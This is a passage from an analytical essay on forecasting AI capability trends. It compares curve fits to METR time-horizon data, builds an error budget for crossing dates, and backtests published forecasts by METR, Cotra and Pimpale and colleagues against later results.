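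1. Fit each curve to the earliest data, with at least four or five points.
2. Predict the later scores, and record the typical error over the next six months.
3. Add one more observation to the fitted data and repeat, then average the errors.
4. Drop observations one at a time, or in small blocks, and check whether a different curve would have won.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress since 2023 had accelerated rather than followed one straight line. Two lines described the data best, one for reasoning models (which write out a chain of reasoning before answering) and one for other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

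More frequent releases can make progress look faster, even when the best score on a given day is unchanged. Epoch AI checked for this by preparing the data in four ways, including daily interpolation between record-setting models, and its main conclusions held in all four.

The three positive results are not independent, because they draw on many of the same models and all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. In those fields, a program can check the answer and developers can train directly for success. A single change in training around late 2024 could have produced all three results. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

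The WeirdML result also does not show that progress was steady, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test has little power to detect a break. To see how large a change such a test needs, suppose a forecaster compares two periods of two years on the time-horizon scale, each with six evenly spaced models and a scatter of 0.7 doublings. The standard error is then 0.42 doublings a year for each slope and 0.59 for the difference between them. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the pace would have to change by at least 1.7 doublings a year, roughly the difference between a 7-month and a 3.6-month doubling time.

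If one of the periods lasts only a year and has four models, the trend must change by at least 2.9 doublings a year for the change to be reliably detected. So an increase from 1.7 to 3.4 doublings a year would usually go undetected.

Epoch's tests are good evidence that one straight line since 2023 is the wrong description of progress in mathematics and programming, but they are much less useful for choosing a replacement. On any one measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. Curves that agree over the six months of the test can also predict dates years apart for reaching a distant threshold.

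### Four shapes that fit the same data

The Bayesian reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* measures how much the shape matters. Moss fitted METR's individual task results with four trends in ability:

- a straight line, with a constant doubling time
- a quadratic, whose slope increases by the same amount each year
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down
- an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling.

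Moss scored each fit on how well it predicted results it had not been fitted to. The four scores differed by at most about six points, and the fits were almost equally well calibrated, but their predicted dates for 50% success are far apart. The table gives the mean dates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
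| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Moss's doubling-time interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months applies only to the straight line in the first row, because the other shapes have no constant doubling time. At the 125-year threshold, the quadratic's mean date of December 2029 is a year and a half before the straight line's date interval begins.

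If the first three shapes are given equal weight, the forecast date of the one-month crossing has a standard deviation of about 6 months, compared with just under 4 months for the straight line alone. For the 125-year crossing, the standard deviation is 17 months, compared with 7. Disagreement between the shapes accounts for about half of the combined variance for the one-month crossing and more than 60% for the 125-year crossing. The equal weights are a judgment, and the calculation leaves out the S-curve.

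Predicting individual results left out of the fit is an easy test for a forecasting curve, because it mostly measures how well each shape fills gaps among AI models already in the data, where all four shapes nearly agree. A poor score would count against a shape, but equal scores are almost no evidence about the years ahead. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so it came from the assumption rather than from METR's data.

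Data from older models may help distinguish between the shapes. Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss that data going back to 2019 exist and that most of the curves would fit them badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. There is good reason to doubt the quadratic in particular, because if its slope rises steadily after 2023, it falls steadily going backwards and eventually becomes negative, which would mean that older models were better than their successors.

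Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data. Their scores differed by only about three points, and none of the smooth curves fit the bend between the older and newer models well. Moss prefers to leave the old models out because the trend changed after them. Kwa is right that a curve offered as a law of progress should fit all of the history. But because of the bend, the old models are more useful for judging whether the pace can change than for choosing which smooth curve to extend. A line with a break in it, which Moss did not try, would probably be a better candidate.

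### METR's case for a straight line

METR keeps the two-parameter exponential, which is a straight line on its logarithmic chart. Kwa and colleagues found that it fitted the 12 original AI models very closely, while a linear rise in hours and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They expected a third parameter to fit the noise. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit past data at least as well, whether or not it forecasts better.

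They rejected an S-curve for a related reason. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so until growth visibly slows, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

This is a good argument for using the straight line as the central forecast, but it does not justify basing the interval on that line alone. A dozen models are too few to estimate a third parameter reliably, so its true value could be far from zero. Fixing it at zero excludes that possibility from the interval, so weak data lead to a smaller reported uncertainty.

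There is also reason to expect the trend to bend upward eventually. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, however long, with a success rate of at least 50% would have an infinite 50% horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, horizons must at some point have grown faster than any exponential, though it is unknown when that would begin. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR gives an example from the AI Futures Project's forecast, where changing one parameter can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. That parameter sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes.

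Growth in horizons would also speed up if difficulty levels off among tasks longer than 30 hours, the possibility that Nguyen and Fithian raised.

Kwa and colleagues at METR write in the caption to their chart of crossing dates that the date interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work. They call these "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". If that means more than half of the total variance, an 80% interval that included them would be at least 1.4 times as wide as the published one, or 2.8 years instead of about two.

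### An error budget

In the running example, each of these errors can be stated in doublings, as how far the forecast could miss the threshold at the predicted date, 3.5 years from now. The table gives a running total of their squares. The half-width in the last column is 1.96 times the square root of that total, divided by the slope of 2 doublings a year.

| Source of error | Standard error in doublings | Squared | Running total | 95% half-width |
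|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past slope | 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 years |
| Today's level | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.99 years |
| Scatter of models | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.51 | 1.20 years |
| Threshold | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 1.55 years |
| Change in the slope | 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 | 3.06 | 5.57 | 2.31 years |

In the last row, for example, the square root of 5.57 is 2.36 doublings. Dividing by 2 gives 1.18 years, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.31 years.

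A doubling-time interval describes only the error in the first row. That error contributes 14% of the final variance, so the full interval is 2.7 times as wide as it would be with that error alone.

The data support some of these inputs better than others. In a real forecast, a bootstrap or joint fit to the data would supply the first two. The scatter is partly measured, but using it assumes that future models will vary around the line as much as past ones did. The threshold's standard error, which represents the factor-of-four doubt about the right task length, is a judgment. So is the last input, a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year for the difference between the future slope and the past one.

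That last number looks low if the past slope comes from a long trend. METR's fitted slope rose from 1.8 doublings a year for 2019–2025 to about 3.3 in November 2026, a change of 1.5. A forecaster who starts from the recent slope has already included that change but still has to allow for another.

Raising the allowance to 1.0 increases the half-width to 3.8 years, which is longer than the predicted wait. Fieller's interval then has no upper limit, partly because the bell curve makes a complete halt a realistic possibility. Stating the allowance as a ratio would be more sensible. If the future slope is probably between half and twice the past one, this source of uncertainty alone gives a range of 1.75 to 7 years for the wait.

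Even with the original inputs, the symmetric half-width is an approximation. It puts the crossing between 1.2 and 5.8 years from now, whereas Fieller's method gives 1.9 to 8.1 years. The budget also treats the errors as independent, and allowing for the correlation between the level and the slope, as calculated earlier, raises the half-width slightly, to about 2.4 years.

Each source's share of the variance depends heavily on how far away the threshold is. The next table shows these shares for three distances, using the same inputs.

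| Doublings left | Past slope | Level | Scatter | Threshold | Change in the slope | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 12% | 24% | 49% | 12% | 1.4 years |
| 7 | 14% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 55% | 2.3 years |
| 17.6 | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 75% | 5.0 years |

The forecast date for a 125-year threshold, 17.6 doublings away, depends almost entirely on whether the pace changes. If the threshold is near, a forecaster learns more by defining the required capability precisely and measuring current models well than by refining the doubling time.

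Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so a one-month horizon is only 2.6 doublings away. The largest remaining uncertainty about when models will reach it is probably what should count as a month of work.

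## How published intervals compare with what happened

Some entries in an error budget are guesses, so forecasters need to compare old forecasts with what happened. Few published date intervals for AI are old enough to check, and the best-known one doesn't begin until mid-2028. But by December 2026, models had crossed several lower thresholds on the same trend, and forecasters could check some forecasts for 2025 and 2026.

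### Backtesting a date interval

A forecaster can test a method without waiting, by running it on old data. This is called backtesting:

1. Pick a past date and remove everything published after it.
2. Fit the trend to the remaining data, and calculate an interval for the date when a model first reaches some threshold.
3. Check whether that model came out before, inside or after the interval.
4. Repeat with other starting dates and thresholds. If the method works, about 80% of its 80% intervals contain the true date.

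In the first version of METR's paper, from March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. They estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. The table extends that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to three thresholds that models have since crossed.

| Threshold | Predicted date | Range from the doubling-time interval | First model past it | Early by |
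|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Sep 2025 | Aug to Nov 2025 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 2 months |
| 4 hours | Apr 2026 | Feb to Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 5 months |
| 8 hours | Nov 2026 | Jul 2026 to Mar 2027 | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 10 months |

All three models came out before the range began (GPT-5 by only 11 days). The last row is the weakest evidence, because METR measured Opus 4.6 on its newer suite, and correcting for noise puts the model's horizon just under 8 hours.

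These ranges are too narrow because they include only the error in the doubling time. Individual models also scatter around METR's long trend by about 0.75 doublings, which adds roughly ten months either way. When this scatter is included, all three dates fall inside their intervals. But every model arrived earlier than the central estimate, and by a growing amount, so the intervals were still centered too late.

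A backtest has to use the numbers that were available at the time. METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when it changed its task suite. A forecaster who backtests with the revised figure is using information nobody had in 2025. The same problem arises if the forecaster chose the method after seeing how the trend turned out.

Another mistake is to test only thresholds that models have already crossed. This leaves out thresholds that are taking longer than predicted, so the method looks more biased towards late dates than it is. Even when every threshold is included, predictions that are too late are exposed sooner than predictions that are too early. For example, METR's interval for a one-month horizon could already have proved too late, but nobody can know that it was too early until mid-2031. Forecasts of a score on a fixed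 date avoid this problem because those that are too high and those that are too low are exposed on the same day.

### Why one trend gives few independent tests

The three rows in the table are closer to one test than to three, because they share a starting model and a slope, and because a single speed-up in 2025 explains all three misses.

Making forecasts more often doesn't help much either, because forecasts made a month apart use nearly the same data and depend on nearly the same future events. Suppose a forecaster predicts the same crossing every month for a year, and the errors in any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula given earlier for repeated attempts at a task, the twelve forecasts contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

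Epoch AI's test for acceleration shows how short the period for checking forecasts against outcomes is. For METR's time horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024, and the report came out in April 2026. That is only long enough to check four non-overlapping six-month forecasts, or one two-year forecast.

It takes many tests to tell whether published intervals are reliable. With n independent tests, the share of 80% intervals that contain the true date has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n). At 16 tests this is 10 percentage points, just enough to distinguish intervals that hold 80% of the time from those that hold 60%. Sixteen non-overlapping two-year forecasts of a single trend would take 32 years. Other benchmarks can add tests, but these are not fully independent, because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks and a change in training methods affects many of them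 at once.

### METR's interval for a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for when the trend would reach a 167-hour horizon, though another part of their paper ends the interval in mid-2030. They also gave a date of early 2027 in case the faster pace of 2024–2025 continued.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the remaining 2.6 doublings would take about 9.5 months, and horizons would reach the threshold in September 2027. That is ten months before the interval starts and about 2.3 years before its midpoint at the end of 2029.

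September 2027 is a projection, and the interval could still turn out to be right if the remaining doublings take at least 7.3 months on average, twice as long as recent ones. Even a return to the 207-day doubling time in Kwa and colleagues' paper, the long-run trend behind the interval, would put the crossing in May 2028, slightly before the interval begins.

The change of tasks makes the comparison less certain, but probably not by enough to make the interval correct. If the 3.6-month pace continues, horizons measured on the new tasks would have to be more than six times the true values for the crossing to happen as late as mid-2028. The best models' true horizons would then be about 4 hours, less than Opus 4.5 achieved on the original suite a year earlier.

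The new tasks may give shorter horizons than the old ones. At 3.6 months per doubling, a trend that reached 27 hours in November 2026 would have been at about 4 hours in February, when METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Part of that gap could be noise in the Opus 4.6 result, or that model could have been well above the trend. But joining old and new measurements is risky, because going from 12 hours to 27 in nine and a half months would imply a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice the one that Kinniment and colleagues found.

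People could also disagree about what a one-month horizon would show. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kwa and colleagues' interval is for the horizon on software tasks, so a model that reaches 167 hours on those tasks should count as reaching one month, even if it can't do a month of work that depends on judgment.

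METR had warned that the interval did not account for future changes in the trend. It is best read as a conditional forecast that the crossing would probably come between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the pace of 2019–2025 continued. That pace did not continue, so readers who took the interval as METR's full view of when one-month AI would arrive were probably misled by more than two years, though Kwa and colleagues had also given the faster alternative. That alternative will probably be too early, since reaching 167 hours by early 2027 would take 2.6 doublings in about four months.

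### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon of any model at the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra later explained on Planned Obsolescence that the long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she set the median higher because growth might have sped up.

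Seven weeks later, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra judged this forecast much too conservative and instead guessed a horizon of over 100 hours, if METR could still measure horizons that long. The January forecast implied a probability of about 1% for a horizon above 100 hours, if the forecast is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

The table shows what Opus 4.6's horizon implies for the end of 2026 at three doubling times that METR had estimated.

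| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 7.6 hours (corrected for noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 38 hours | 24 hours |
| 131 days | 68 hours | 43 hours |
| 89 days | 156 hours | 99 hours |

Getting well past 100 hours requires both the uncorrected horizon and a pace near the fastest estimate. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and had other reasons for the revision. Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Those are reasonable grounds for a higher forecast, but a record score is more likely than most to have been raised by luck, so a single record is weak evidence for such a large revision.

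The November measurement of 27 hours is close to the January median, at about the 58th percentile. Another six weeks of growth at the recent pace would bring the figure to 35 hours by the end of the year, still below Cotra's 80th percentile. Taken at face value, the January forecast looks good and the March one looks far too high.

The result depends on the task suite. If horizons are shorter on the new tasks by a factor of nearly three, as the comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests, 27 hours corresponds to about 75 hours on the old scale. That is well outside the January range and much closer to the March guess. Cotra's forecasts were about tasks like those in the old suite, which could no longer measure the best models, so which forecast was better may never be known.

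Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. People can usually divide a month-long project into pieces and give them to different workers, which is very hard to do with a one-hour task. If AI agents can divide projects too, their horizons could rise quickly once they can handle each piece reliably. The one-month crossing would also then come earlier than a line through past horizons would put it.

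### Benchmark forecasts for early 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested their methods and then published forecasts that can now be compared with real scores.

The main method first fits a straight line to the leading models' Elo ratings as a function of release date. These ratings come from users choosing between two models' answers. The method then fits an S-curve that converts an Elo rating into a benchmark score.

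One backtest split 38 models into four groups by release date and predicted each group's scores on six benchmarks from the groups before it. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points when release dates were used to predict Elo ratings and those ratings were used to predict scores, compared with 12.5 points when scores were predicted directly from release dates. Replacing Elo with a combined score from several benchmarks lowered the error to 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for nearly all the models needed.

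Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer forecasts. The backtest measured errors in scores but did not check how often an interval for a date contained the true date, so the date intervals they published were untested.

| Threshold | Central date | 95% interval | Extends before | Extends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | Mar 2026 | Oct 2025 to Sep 2027 | 5 months | 18 months |
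| 90% on Cybench (cybersecurity) | Dec 2026 | Apr 2026 to Apr 2029 | 8 months | 28 months |
| Expert level on RE-Bench | Dec 2026 | Aug 2025 to May 2033 | 16 months | 77 months |

All three intervals have the long late tail that comes from dividing by an uncertain slope.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was 87%, but the best result at that point was about 81%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The six-point error is smaller than the typical error in the backtest. On the logit scale, at the forecast's rate of progress, actual progress was roughly three months behind. The predicted date interval for reaching 90% has not been contradicted, because no model had reached that score when the interval began and it runs until September 2027.

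The 87% forecast was for agents that developers had carefully tuned for the benchmark. With a simple, untuned agent, the forecast for the same month was 54%, and the central date for reaching 90% was January 2028, almost two years later than with tuned agents. The dates differ because a model's score depends on the agent built around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

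On RE-Bench, models were probably ahead of the central forecast. In early 2026, ten months before the central date, Opus 4.6 passed most of its attempts on four of the five tasks in METR's suite. The comparison is rough because METR's pass mark, the average score of people who worked for about eight hours, may differ from the expert level in the forecast. The forecast interval was almost eight years wide, so it was very unlikely to miss. That width was justified given how little eight models' scores could show, but it makes the interval almost useless for planning.

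Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, but their forecast for SWE-bench Verified turned out slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* forecast faster progress on the benchmark and was also too optimistic. In a comment on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, Aaron Staley pointed out that the scenario had a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

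The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a less useful test. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Its newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the trend and five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. But without a prediction interval, there is no set distance above the trend at which a score counts as a miss. Scores also change as Epoch adds results. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, compared with 169 in the newsletter, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress.

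### Too narrow or in the wrong place

A forecaster can check whether past intervals were too narrow or biased by recording the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. Outcomes cluster near both 0% and 100% if the intervals were too narrow, but mostly at one end if they were biased, such as near 0% when the predicted dates were too late.

METR's interval looks mainly biased. If its date distribution is roughly a bell curve, a crossing in September 2027 would be between the 2nd and 3rd percentiles. The interval would have to be 4.6 years wide instead of three to include that date without moving its midpoint.

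The statistician Robert Winkler's interval score puts the two faults on one scale. For an 80% interval, the score is its width plus ten times the distance by which it misses the actual date, and lower scores are better. If models cross the threshold in September 2027, METR's interval will score 3 + 10 × 0.8, or about 11 years. It would have scored 4.6 if widened equally at both ends just enough to include that date, or 3 if shifted to include it without being widened.

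The original interval could have been moved by January 2026, when METR published the 131-day doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, that pace also gives a crossing in September 2027, and the interval for the doubling time gives a range from May 2027 to February 2028. This range is about a quarter as wide as the original interval, but it contains the current projection. It is too narrow, for all the reasons in the error budget, but its center was much better because it used more recent models.

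Another forecast was overtaken even faster. It used data up to April 2026 to predict the time horizon of models working without written reasoning, with a median of 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from later in 2026, put that model's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, so the model probably reached the 2030 level about three years early.

But forecasters who expected a sharp acceleration in 2025 overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. One of tdo's commenters read the chart of the accelerating trend in *AI 2027* as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes.

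The pace of progress roughly doubled, so forecasts based on the long-run pace were too slow and forecasts of a sudden jump were too fast. This single event accounts for most of the early misses described here. It is good evidence that date intervals should allow for a change of pace, but weak evidence that the next change will also be a speed-up.

Forecasters who move every date earlier to correct for past bias risk counting the speed-up twice, because the 3.6-month doubling time already includes it. If growth slows, forecasts based on that doubling time will be too early.
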